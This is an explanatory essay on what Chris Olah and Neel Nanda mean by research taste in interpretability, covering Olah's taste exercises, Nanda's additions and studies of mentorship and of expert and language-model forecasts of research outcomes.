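# Chris Olah and Neel Nanda on what research taste is and whether it can be taught

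## What Olah and Nanda mean by research taste

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to make choices that have no obvious right answer, such as which problem to work on for the next six months or whether an odd result deserves another week. Scientists in many fields use the phrase, often as if it were an inborn gift. The AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda have tried to explain what taste consists of and how a beginner might acquire it, though their definitions differ slightly.

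Olah has no university degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 podcast interview with the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, he explained that he left university early to support an acquaintance whom the police had accused of making bombs and whom the court cleared. A $100,000 fellowship for young people outside university then paid for two years of independent work. He spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualise what happens inside neural networks, led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and left with colleagues to start the AI company Anthropic. Jay (2026), in *200亿美元…史上最贵AI自媒体*, a Chinese profile from late November, still describes him as an Anthropic co-founder.

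Nanda studied at Cambridge and did several research internships before joining Anthropic, where he worked with Olah on the inner workings of language models. By February 2023, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP, he had left to do independent research and was about to join DeepMind. He was running Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in July 2025.

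Mechanistic interpretability, the field both men work in, is the study of how an AI model works by examining its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. No programmer writes the weights, so nobody knows in advance what procedure they carry out. On AXRP, Nanda compared the work to recovering a program's source code from the compiled file that a computer runs. He also described induction heads, small circuits that let a model find an earlier occurrence of the current text and continue it the same way. He and his Anthropic colleagues first found them in toy models with two layers, then in every transformer (the design behind today's language models) they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters.

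The field is young, and Nanda thinks its lack of a standard method makes judgement unusually important. A researcher trying to explain why a language model lies can't follow a protocol, as they could in a drug trial, and has to decide which part of the model to look at, which tool to trust and what would count as an explanation. Nanda estimates that working out what is happening and what the plan should be often takes more than half of a project. When he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*, he had supervised more than 20 papers and still called the questions of where to start and when to change course "far from settled".

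### Olah: choosing good problems

Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (January 2021) defines taste as, roughly, the ability to choose good problems to work on. Olah labelled the short note rough and warned that he might not stand by it after more thought, so readers should not rely too heavily on its wording.

In the 80,000 Hours interview later that year, he divided being a good researcher into taste and technique. Technique is skill in carrying out research, such as a chemist's handling of vials and pipettes. In machine learning, he thought it included training models, programming well, and even moving quickly around a code editor. He considered taste harder to develop. He said people can pick up technique from each other by programming together at one screen, including parts of it that are hard to put into words.

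In the interview, he used a slightly broader definition, in which taste covers picking good problems and good "avenues to attack those problems". This includes some decisions made after a project has begun, but it is still much narrower than Nanda's definition.

### Nanda: every open-ended decision

In a 2025 series of posts on the research process, Nanda defines research taste as the intuitions and judgements that guide a researcher's important decisions throughout a project when there is no obvious answer. Choosing the problem is the most visible example. He also includes telling a real anomaly from noise, predicting which experiment will give a clear answer, and finding the one claim in messy results that readers should remember. He divides this judgement into four components.

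Intuition is the fast gut feeling that something is promising, dull or suspicious. For example, if a researcher plots how a model represents the days of the week, the seven points might fall on a circle. The plot doesn't prove that the circle matters, but an experienced researcher would still feel drawn to follow it up, and Nanda says that this kind of unexpected structure excites him. Of his four ingredients of taste, intuition is the one people usually mean when they use the word. He thinks it develops slowly, as a researcher repeatedly sees how things turn out.

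A conceptual framework is explicit knowledge of how models work, which techniques exist and what each can show. Its value is clearest when it prevents a mistake. For example, a newcomer who finds that switching off the first block of neurons ruins a model's answer to a particular prompt might conclude that the block has a special role in that prompt. A researcher with the framework knows that the block may matter a great deal for every input, and tests some unrelated prompts before drawing a conclusion.

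The strategic picture is a sense of which questions matter to the field and what people have already tried. Nanda works on interpretability partly to make very capable AI safe, so he asks which findings would help with that. One example is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something, such as a user seeking help with a bioweapon. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are "really boring" and that he had become a convert because they work, though curiosity alone would probably have led him to something more elegant.

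Conviction is a belief in a research direction that keeps a researcher working through months of failure. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda described a "deep seated conviction that models are comprehensible", which let him approach a model expecting to find structure and keep generating guesses about it. Olah has made a similar bet that neural networks can be understood, and he told 80,000 Hours that most other people were not making it.

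Conviction fits awkwardly with the other components of taste, and Nanda seems to have noticed. Even when he listed it, he attributed it largely to personality. In his guide for newcomers to the field, last updated in September 2025, he names only intuition, framework and strategic picture as components, and treats conviction in good directions as a result of taste. He also writes there that coming up with good research ideas is the core of taste, which brings him closer to Olah than his formal definition suggests.

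### Technique, knowledge, luck and confidence

Several other things can make a researcher seem to have good taste. Technique is the easiest to separate from taste in principle, and hiring shows that the two don't always occur together. Nanda says weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team rejects people who otherwise look promising. He separates technique from taste less clearly in his own writing, where he counts debugging code, along with experiment design, as a tactical part of taste that is learned quickly, whereas Olah would call debugging technique.

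Olah and Nanda differ on domain knowledge mainly in how they classify it. In *Research Taste Exercises*, Olah calls theoretical knowledge "table stakes" because taste requires both it and some hands-on work in the area. Nanda counts the same knowledge as one component of taste. On either view, it cannot be the whole of taste, because two people who have read the same papers will still choose different projects.

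Luck is hard to rule out as an explanation for Nanda's early success. When 80,000 Hours asked him how he had accomplished so much so early, he said it was "mostly luck" and gave some credit to taking opportunities as they came. He had entered a tiny field just as interest in it was rising, and in a fast-growing field a person can very quickly become one of the most experienced.

Of the things mistaken for research taste, confidence worries Nanda most. The two are easy to confuse because good taste often comes with conviction, but he warns that people usually become confident long before their intuitions justify it. Many of the people he mentors start out too attached to a flawed idea and engage poorly with criticism. He finds that seeing a few exciting ideas fail tends to correct this.

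### Three test cases

If a student succeeds on a problem that the supervisor chose, the supervisor showed taste and the student showed technique under the definition in Olah's note. Nanda's definition also includes deciding which anomalies to chase and which experiments to run, so the student may have shown a good deal of taste too if they made those decisions. But a supervisor who meets the student every week may have made most of them, and the finished paper will not show who did.

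A problem chosen on a whim can turn out to matter. Olah and Nanda both treat taste as an ability, so one success is very weak evidence of it, and successes arrive slowly. Suppose a researcher without taste picks a good problem one time in four, and a researcher with taste one time in two. After three projects, about 16 per cent of researchers without taste will have two or more successes, and half of those with taste will have fewer than two. A short record therefore often misleads. Reasons given beforehand are better evidence. Olah compares choosing a problem to investing, and told 80,000 Hours that a researcher can beat the market by caring about something others ignore or by having a true insight that few share. Someone who picked a problem by luck would struggle to name either in advance.

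The hardest case is a choice that a whole field admires but that later proves a dead end. Mechanistic interpretability may be going through this now. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, most famously one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues write in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that this apparent mixing led much of the field to stop studying neurons directly and to study features that a second model learns to extract.

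In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence. He blames the mess in the image model used for much of the early work on flaws in the network's design and weak tools. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) suggests how contested it is. Cammarata says the old evidence had convinced him too. Olah thanked him in 2021 for discussing the taste exercises.

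Even if he is right, whether the field had bad taste then depends on the word "good", which both definitions use without explaining. If a good choice is one that was sensible given the evidence at the time, the researchers who followed superposition did nothing wrong. If it is one that turns out well, some of the most experienced people in the field lacked taste on a central question. Olah and Nanda both seem to judge taste by outcomes. Nanda writes of intuitions being correct or incorrect, and Olah asks readers of *Research Taste Exercises* how their community's taste has been wrong over the last few years. On that reading, a mentor's approval is only an estimate of whether an idea is good, and a mentor from the researcher's own community will tend to share its mistakes.

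A field can also leave a research direction for reasons that don't discredit the original choice. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and safety staff need ways to monitor them now. Nanda and seven colleagues had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that his team had given up ambitious reverse engineering.

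### Why the width of the definition matters

Nanda distinguishes tactical taste, which researchers use to choose the next experiment or interpret a result, from strategic taste, which they use to choose a problem or direction. The two differ in their feedback loops, the cycle from making a decision to learning whether it was a good one.

| Decision | Olah | Nanda | Typical wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
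| Which problem to work on | Taste | Strategic taste | Months or years |
| Which line of attack to pursue, and when to drop it | Taste in the interview, absent from the note's definition | Taste | Weeks |
| How to design an experiment | Not singled out | Tactical taste | Hours to days |
| How to read a single result | Not singled out | Tactical taste | Minutes to hours |
| How to write and debug the code | Technique | Debugging listed with tactical taste | Minutes to hours |

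A researcher who finishes one experiment each working day gets more than 200 chances a year to correct a tactical judgement. Olah estimates that researchers get feedback on their choice of problems only a few times a year. Whether taste can be taught is therefore at least two questions, because ordinary practice might well be enough for learning to design experiments but do very little for learning to choose problems.

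Nanda groups all of these skills under one name because he thinks good judgement is fairly general, so getting better at one part of research often helps with the others, for instance by building knowledge that they all use. If so, a beginner who spends a year on quick experiments is also learning, more slowly, to choose problems. He bases this on experience and does not measure it, and he could be wrong. Someone might become excellent at designing experiments for questions that were never worth asking, and mistake a steady run of clear results for proof of good taste. They would discover the mistake late, because at Olah's rate of a few verdicts a year, a five-year doctorate yields perhaps a dozen.

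## How the exercises are meant to build taste

A dozen verdicts in five years is very little to learn from, so Olah and Nanda both look for substitutes that arrive sooner. Olah set out the reasoning in *Research Taste Exercises*, and Nanda credits him as an inspiration for his own version:

1. Taste improves with feedback.
2. Truly testing a research idea takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year.
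3. Proxy feedback, a quick and cheap substitute for the real test such as a mentor's rating, is noisier but far more plentiful.
4. Practising on proxies therefore speeds up learning.

### What the argument assumes

Feedback can only improve judgement if there is a pattern to learn. According to the psychology paper *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), whether to trust a gut feeling depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The exercises help only with the second. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that there isn't really a science of which research questions will work out. He also finds that taste often transfers badly from other fields, and he lists several kinds of interpretability work that were popular for a year or so and then faded. Someone who learned what made a good project during one of those fads may have learned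 something that soon stopped being true.

The claim about slow tests assumes that a project's outcome shows whether the idea was good. But bugs and skilled collaborators also affect the outcome, so a good idea can fail and a poor one can succeed. The wait is also easier to shorten than when Olah wrote in 2021. Nanda now tells newcomers to use AI tools for most of their research code and recommends early projects that give partial results quickly. Faster coding gives researchers results sooner, but it does much less to help them learn whether anyone else will find those results useful.

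Olah hopes that proxies will supply "orders of magnitude more" feedback, and accepts that each piece will be worse. More feedback can make up for lower quality if the errors are random and independent, because such errors tend to cancel, but averaging doesn't remove errors that all point in the same direction. With independent errors, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. If a mentor's rating had five times the typical error of a finished project, it would take 25 ratings to match one project, and a mentor who rated 200 ideas in a year would supply as much information as eight projects.

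The conclusion also holds only if the pupil learns something that carries over to new ideas. A pupil who memorised which topics a mentor likes would score higher on the exercise without necessarily improving their research.

### Training a researcher like a neural network

Nanda compares a researcher to a neural network in training. A network starts with arbitrary weights and makes bad predictions, and training adjusts the weights a little after each error. In supervised learning, every example comes with a label, the answer the network should have given. In reinforcement learning, the network tries things and receives a reward, often long after the decision that earned it and with no indication of which decision that was. Nanda likens a mentor's answers to labelled examples and a researcher's own projects to the slow trial and error of reinforcement learning. Published papers also provide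 examples, but they are a biased sample because failed projects are seldom published.

The comparison suggests that a pupil can learn faster by getting more examples or by learning more from each. It understates what a good mentor can do, because a pupil can ask why an idea scored 3, and one explanation may correct their judgement of a whole class of ideas. But it also shows a weakness in the method, since a network trained on one person's labels learns to predict those labels whether or not they are right.

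### Olah's exercises

Olah told 80,000 Hours that the rating exercise is probably the most useful of his five. The researcher lists some ideas, a mentor they respect scores each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss any ideas they still disagree about after some reflection. A researcher who isn't persuaded can run the experiment, which tests the idea directly instead of using the mentor's score as a proxy.

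He also suggests that researchers watch other people try ideas they have already had, and compare the results with what they expected. Anyone who brainstorms seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Seeing one of them in somebody else's paper can hurt, but Olah calls it precious feedback for free, and unlike a rating, it comes from someone who tried the idea. However, groups tend to publish their successes, so the ideas a researcher sees tested will look better on average than they were. A researcher who didn't write down what they expected will also easily misremember having been right.

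Two of the exercises produce no scores. In one, the researcher asks colleagues why they work on their problems, how they choose them and how they see research as a whole. Olah has noticed that PhD students often spend a short meeting with a visiting researcher pitching their own project, and suspects they would get more from asking these questions. In the other, the researcher reads the history of science and considers why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. History includes outcomes that took decades to become clear, which no mentor can provide. But histories also give more attention to people who turned out to be right, so a reader could easily come to admire stubbornness without seeing how often it fails.

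The remaining exercise is to question one's own taste and that of one's community, which matters most when the mentor is wrong.

Olah recommends these exercises cautiously. He thinks his taste has improved, that doing some exercises like these helped, and that they have helped the occasional person he mentored or managed. But he gained years of research experience over the same period, so his own improvement is weak evidence that the exercises work.

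### Three failure modes

Olah describes three common ways in which taste goes wrong, and all of them limit what a researcher can learn from.

Some researchers become too attached to one direction, often one they entered by circumstance. Olah suggests they spend a week or two listing the other directions that look most promising, then ask which they would choose if starting from scratch. He recommends repeating this every year or two as needed.

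Others lack knowledge of the area, or try to pick the perfect problem before getting any hands-on experience. He advises them to help with someone else's project, where they will learn a lot without committing to a long-term direction, or to do short projects of their own.

The last group work somewhere that doesn't suit their interests. Olah has met PhD students who change their ideas to suit an adviser, and he thinks these compromises make the research worse and deprive the student of practice in choosing. This can happen even when the adviser nominally supports the student. People in this position can move, or temporarily adopt their research group's interests and try to show good taste within them. Olah generally favours moving, once the student has reflected a lot and found something that actively excites them. The rating exercise would work badly in such a research group, because a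 low score might only mean that the adviser finds the topic dull.

### Nanda's additions

Nanda's main change to the rating exercise is that the researcher scores every idea privately before looking at the mentor's scores. This matters because the mentor's score tends to look obvious once the researcher has seen it, and a researcher who never committed to a score can't tell how far off they were.

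Nanda extends the same principle to ordinary meetings. Before each one, the pupil writes down their questions and the answers they expect from the mentor, then asks about any answer that surprises them. They also repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask what they have missed. Nanda calls this one of his most effective tactics for learning from people. It checks whether the pupil has understood both the answer and the reasoning behind it, which they can use on the next idea.

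A researcher can do a similar exercise without a mentor by reading a paper's introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then reading on to compare. Nanda warns that many papers are flawed and that new researchers too often assume the authors had a good reason for everything. The exercise is better for learning how people design experiments than for learning which problems to choose, since the authors have already chosen the problem and got far enough to publish.

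Nanda recommends that researchers keep a running log of their own projects and spend at least an hour on a post-mortem after each one, even if it took only a few days. The log should include why an experiment seemed like the right choice at the time. In the post-mortem, researchers ask what worked, what surprised them, and whether the outcome came from luck, execution or judgement. Preetum Nakkiran, who replied to Olah's note, suggested a more formal version in which researchers, before committing more than a month to a project, write a few pages on why the question is interesting and what they expect to find.

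### The rating exercise with invented numbers

Nanda advises setting aside at least an hour to write down at least 20 ideas, putting quantity before quality. Suppose a pupil in interpretability does this, scores the ideas privately, and then gets the mentor's scores. All the numbers here are invented. The pupil's average is 5.7 and the mentor's is 5.5, so neither is much more generous than the other. On 15 of the ideas they differ by two points or less. These are the other five:

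| Idea | Pupil | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully reverse-engineer a toy model that does arithmetic | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Check whether a probe beats simply asking the model | 3 | 8 | −5 |
| Train a larger version of a standard feature extractor | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Look for labelling errors in a popular dataset | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Prove a theorem about superposition | 8 | 5 | +3 |

The pupil seems to overrate elegant or ambitious projects and underrate dull checks. No single score would have revealed that.

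The mentor and pupil discuss the toy model first. The mentor explains that earlier papers have shown that researchers can sometimes reverse-engineer such small models, and that another success would reveal little about large language models. Nanda holds roughly this view, though he once did such work himself. The pupil learns something about the literature and can now ask what anyone would do differently if each of the other 19 ideas worked. They might then lower their score for the theorem to a 6 without further help.

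The mentor may instead have misread a one-line description. Perhaps the pupil meant to use the toy model to check a new tool, because researchers already know the right answer for that model. The mentor then raises the score to 6, and the pupil has learned to describe ideas more clearly but nothing about how to choose them.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used a similar procedure to build a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion they agreed barely more often than chance. Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21 per cent to different views of how much importance, tractability and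 novelty should count. In 17 per cent of cases one of the pair had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know the relevant earlier work.

A pupil should treat these causes differently. A mentor can fix a gap in reading within minutes. If they disagree about how a technique will behave, it makes sense to run the experiment, as Olah suggests, since the mentor may be wrong. If the pupil and mentor care about different things, the pupil can learn to predict the mentor's score but has no reason to adopt it.

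At two minutes an idea, the mentor scores all 20 ideas in 40 minutes, whereas one researcher would need five years to test them at three months each.

### The mentor's accuracy sets the limit

A pupil who practised until they scored every new idea the same as the mentor would predict real outcomes exactly as well as the mentor does. If half of the mentor's favourite ideas succeed, half of the pupil's will too, because they are the same ideas.

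A pupil who copies a mentor's taste imperfectly will usually judge ideas less well than the mentor does. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If the mentor's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with eventual success, and the pupil's have a correlation of 0.8 with the mentor's, the pupil's correlation with success is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This assumes that the pupil's departures from the mentor's scores are unrelated to which ideas succeed. To do better than the mentor, the pupil has to depart from those scores in the right places, and can't learn where those are by copying.

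More ratings don't solve this. A mentor's score for an idea has three parts:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Say the mentor overrates ideas that resemble their own work by 3 points, and their mood typically adds a random error of 2 points. One rating of such an idea will typically be wrong by about 3.6 points, the square root of 3² + 2². After 16 ratings of similar ideas, the random error in the average falls to 0.5 points, but the total error is still about 3.0. The pupil may now be slightly more reliable than the mentor on a bad day, but will overrate the same kind of idea with more confidence.

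Nanda's career shows that this can happen with a good mentor. He used to be very excited about the ambitious reverse engineering that his team has since given up. A student who had learned to copy his scores exactly back then would have learned to rate highly the work he now advises against. He also warns that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. Christian Szegedy, another researcher who replied to Olah, blamed most of his errors on following the advice of mentors he respected.

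Olah's exercise in questioning one's community is a partial remedy. The researcher reviews the community's past mistakes and considers where it might be wrong now, even if they aren't sure. They also look for a neighbouring school with different taste, state the strongest version of its view, and work out why they agree or disagree. Finally, they ask what their taste is for, such as understanding, enjoyment or making the world better, and whether their current problems serve that goal.

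This can expose a bias that every mentor in a group shares, which averaging their scores wouldn't remove, but it can't show which school is right. When a researcher finds that two schools disagree by 5 points on an idea, that idea is a good one to gather real evidence about, by testing it or watching someone else test it.

### What to learn first

Nanda recommends learning research skills roughly in order of how quickly feedback arrives. Writing and debugging experiments come first. Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck and writing up results come next, with feedback in days. Feedback takes weeks for decisions about which experiment to run next, when to change direction and which ideas are bad. Coming up with good ideas is last. He therefore expects people to learn to reject bad ideas sooner than they learn to produce good ones. This is encouraging for the rating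 exercise, which mostly trains people to judge existing ideas.

He turns this order into three stages:

- **Learning the basics.** This takes at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours, and includes coding a small transformer and trying the main techniques.
- **Small projects.** For two to four weeks, the newcomer does throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about whether the ideas are good.
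- **Working up to full projects.** The newcomer works in sprints of one or two weeks, reviews each one, and by default moves to something else unless the project looks truly promising. Practice in generating and choosing ideas starts here.

Until then, Nanda's advice to beginners is "just don't worry about research taste". He says they should get problems from a mentor or by repeating and extending a published paper. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, he suggests relying on a mentor for problems for the first project or two. Someone without a mentor can pick an unambitious project and drop it if it goes badly.

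Olah's warning against hunting for the perfect problem leads to similar advice, since helping with someone else's project is also a way of borrowing a problem. They differ more on when to start practising taste. Olah sets no order, so a beginner could try his rating exercise in the first week. Nanda would treat it as optional at that point, and thinks taste is much easier to learn after the skills that are quicker to pick up. A newcomer who has never trained a probe may not understand why the mentor rated an idea about probes an 8. But the exercise takes only 40 minutes, so a beginner with a willing mentor has little reason to wait.

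The sprints carry a larger risk, because two weeks of work doesn't test every idea fairly. Someone who works in two-week sprints decides whether to continue about 26 times a year, compared with Olah's review every year or two, so they are much less likely to waste a year on a bad idea. But a project that needs four months of building tools before it produces anything will look like a failure at each review, and a researcher who learns from those reviews may come to prefer ideas that produce results quickly. Andy Matuschak, also replying to Olah, described rushing to carry out an idea as soon as it seems feasible, when he can often find a deeper version by thinking about it for longer. Nanda allows people to continue when a project is going well, but an idea that takes longer to produce results may show no sign of going well in its first two weeks.

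## Whether taste comes from apprenticeship, repetition or talent

Olah's and Nanda's exercises assume that people can learn taste, and the most useful ones assume that a mentor can pass it on. But taste might come mainly from long experience, regardless of the teacher, or be a talent that a few people have from the start. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

If taste comes from apprenticeship, researchers whose mentors had good taste should judge ideas better than equally experienced researchers who had poor mentors or none. If it comes from repetition, researchers should improve with every idea they follow to its outcome, so senior researchers should judge ideas better than junior ones. If it is mostly talent, some people should judge ideas well early on and stay ahead when everyone gets the same training.

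Nanda thinks all three play a part. He thinks that people largely learn taste, that a mentor may speed this up more than anything else, and that talent is important. He attributes conviction mostly to personality. His evidence is his own experience, including a fairly good success rate for recommendations he makes on gut feeling. Olah is more cautious. In *Research Taste Exercises* he treats asking a mentor as "a cheap proxy", which suggests that the mentor mainly supplies more repetition. Neither man's experience can settle the question, because a mentor who picks promising people, trains them for years and watches them improve would see much the same thing under all three explanations.

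### Advice to ignore mentors

Olah's note also includes replies from two researchers who distrust mentors. Christian Szegedy blamed most of his errors on respected mentors and wrote that most of his best work began with ideas everybody called useless or uninteresting. He thinks a research idea has to be ahead of other people's or defy conventional wisdom, and that defying it takes less skill but more courage. Sergey Gorbunov's only advice to students about taste is not to listen to advisers or established researchers, who have their own agendas and ways of thinking. He sees graduate school as the one place where people can fail as often as they need to, which is an argument for repetition without apprenticeship.

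Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned about survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing lessons only from people who succeeded. If 100 students ignore a mentor who calls their ideas useless, and the mentor is right about 95 of them, the other five will correctly remember that their mentor was wrong. Those five are the ones people later ask for advice. Olah added that researchers differ in maturity at different points in their careers. He suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

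This doesn't fully answer Szegedy. A mentor's judgement comes from ideas people have already tried, so it is probably least reliable for ideas that resemble none of them. A student who followed a good mentor's ratings might have fewer failures but also fewer important successes. The mentor would be unlikely to notice, because people rarely try the ideas a mentor rejects.

### Nanda's change of direction

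Nanda contributed to at least two of the lines of interpretability work that he now calls fads. One was the study of toy models that learn mathematical tasks, including his work on grokking, in which a small model memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The other was a series of small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to extract features from another model. He has also given up on fully reverse engineering models.

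In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said his team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first six months they tried to improve measures such as how well an autoencoder could reconstruct what a model was computing, and he doesn't think he learned much from this. Then they started testing the autoencoders on tasks with objective answers. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler tools such as probes beat them when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

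A pupil who copied Nanda's taste in early 2024 would have overrated such work too. He thinks the work made some sense while autoencoders looked as if they might transform the field. A pupil who had asked for his reasons could have lowered their ratings when the breakthrough didn't come, but one who had learned only to predict his scores would have had no reason to. His scepticism about exciting results would have remained useful to both.

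Nanda says measurable results changed his mind, which is how people should learn if taste comes from repetition. But it isn't certain that he was wrong before. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, arguing that it is far from dead and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that describe a model's behaviour more faithfully.

Olah's current view is less clear. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he compared understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering the core of the Linux operating system without knowing anything about it. He called understanding an entire network very hard, but thought researchers might understand small portions and gradually extend them. Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from full understanding by 2026, but that doesn't establish what Olah himself thinks. He and Nanda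 may now disagree about a goal they once shared, in which case a student who wants to copy an expert's taste would have to choose between them.

### Studies of mentors and their students

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) compared scientists whose mentors later won a prize with similar scientists whose mentors didn't. Those mentored by future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become scientific superstars. Uzzi told Chemistry World that "superstar" status included citations in the top 25 per cent of the field. Since the mentors won their prizes later, their fame during the training can't explain the gap, although a newly famous mentor can still help a former student.

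The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. In Kellogg Insight, Uzzi said it was up to the student to do something new with the mentor's tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to put into words. If so, Szegedy could be right about mentors' opinions of particular ideas and still have benefited from his apprenticeship.

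Talent could produce the same pattern. Promising students may seek out promising mentors, and mentors may choose them for qualities that aren't in the data. Matching students on what researchers can measure reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Prizes and citations also depend on technique, luck and reputation, not only taste.

Having more than one mentor seems to help, but it carries some risk. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* reports that biomedical researchers were more likely to get an independent position if their graduate and postdoctoral mentors had published dissimilar work. Once independent, however, they trained more researchers if their own publications resembled their graduate mentor's. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, followed more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics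 and related areas of physics and chemistry. Students benefited from having several supervisors. Those whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to supervise many PhD students later, but also more likely to supervise none. The number of students someone trains is a poor measure of their taste, but the result suggests a risk in Olah's advice to learn from neighbouring schools, since combining two schools' views can produce something new but often fails.

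### Whether experienced researchers judge ideas better

If repetition builds taste, experts should be able to tell which ideas in their own field will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, using pairs of methods from recent conference papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, which method in a pair had scored better on a set of standard tests, so every pair had a right answer. The researchers had written an average of 18.6 papers, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged.

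The majority vote of each group of five was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), slightly worse than chance. With so few pairs, a group whose true accuracy was 60 per cent would do this badly about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues also picked the best performer on each topic after seeing the results, and these five people together got 60 per cent right. Guessing could produce a score that high, so the result isn't evidence that a few experts have taste. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people guess independently on that many, the best of them will get about 69 per cent right on average, or somewhat less if they tend to guess alike.

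In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) ran a larger test in management research. They turned 120 published articles into short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods, results and names. Judges guessed which of four tiers of journal had published each article, so random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. The 48 journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2 per cent, and the 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers averaged 31.7 per cent. Each senior judge rated only eight pitches, so the gap could be due to chance. Leaving out ties, majority votes were correct 41.6 per cent of the time in the senior group and 40.8 per cent in the junior group. Career stage, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict accuracy.

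These results count against the idea that taste simply grows with seniority, but they test only a narrow part of taste. A method can do well on standard tests without being important, and a prestigious journal can publish a dull paper. Gong and colleagues also counted a guess as wrong if it was one tier out, although the senior judges agreed moderately well on the rough order of the pitches. In both studies the judges saw strangers' ideas and spent only minutes on them (an average of 9.1 minutes per judgement in Wen and colleagues' test), whereas a mentor can ask questions. Every idea had also led to a published paper, so the judges didn't have to reject hopeless ones, which is the skill Nanda expects people to learn sooner. Neither study included interpretability.

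Psychologists have found similar unevenness elsewhere. According to Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expert judgement exists but develops only under certain conditions. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* adds that the same professional is often expert at some tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud much less well. A researcher's tactical taste could likewise be better or worse than their strategic taste.

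Ratings can also be wrong about a whole class of ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from human experts and some from a language model. Once the work was complete, reviewers' scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the model's ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness before the work, against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards they scored 4.13 against 4.78, though that final difference wasn't statistically significant. The reviewers seem to have shared a tendency to overrate ideas that sounded good. The average for the human ideas barely changed, but this doesn't show that reviewers had judged each one correctly, since rises and falls can cancel out.

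### Learning from outcomes and from stated reasons

In both tests of research judgement, language models that had learned from past outcomes did much better than the experts, which suggests that research outcomes are at least partly predictable, despite the experts' poor scores. *Conditions for intuitive expertise* describes a different case, in which political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, probably because the task was impossible.

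Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs labelled only with the winner. Its accuracy on newer pairs rose from 51.4 to 77.0 per cent. The trained model got 64.4 per cent of the experts' 45 pairs right when paired with a system that looked up relevant papers. When they instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was about 48 per cent. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their best model, trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with the journal's tier, reached 59.2 per cent, while one rewarded for reasoning its way to the right tier reached 40.3 per cent.

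So there are patterns to learn, at least in what wins on tests and what journals accept. Gong and colleagues conclude that much of taste is tacit and that examples convey it better than explanations. If the same is true of people, a pupil would learn more from watching a mentor judge hundreds of ideas than from hearing the mentor's principles.

However, the reasoning in these experiments was nothing like a good mentor's. In Wen and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 learned from its own explanations, written when its predictions were barely better than chance, and the researchers suspect that many were unsound. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave a small model better examples of reasoning, then rewarded it for correct predictions. It reached 71.35 per cent, against 77.1 per cent for a version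 that learned from outcomes alone. Better reasoning removed most of the disadvantage. Mule and colleagues also note that researchers often work out why a method succeeded only after seeing the results, which is a reason to be cautious about the explanations in published papers.

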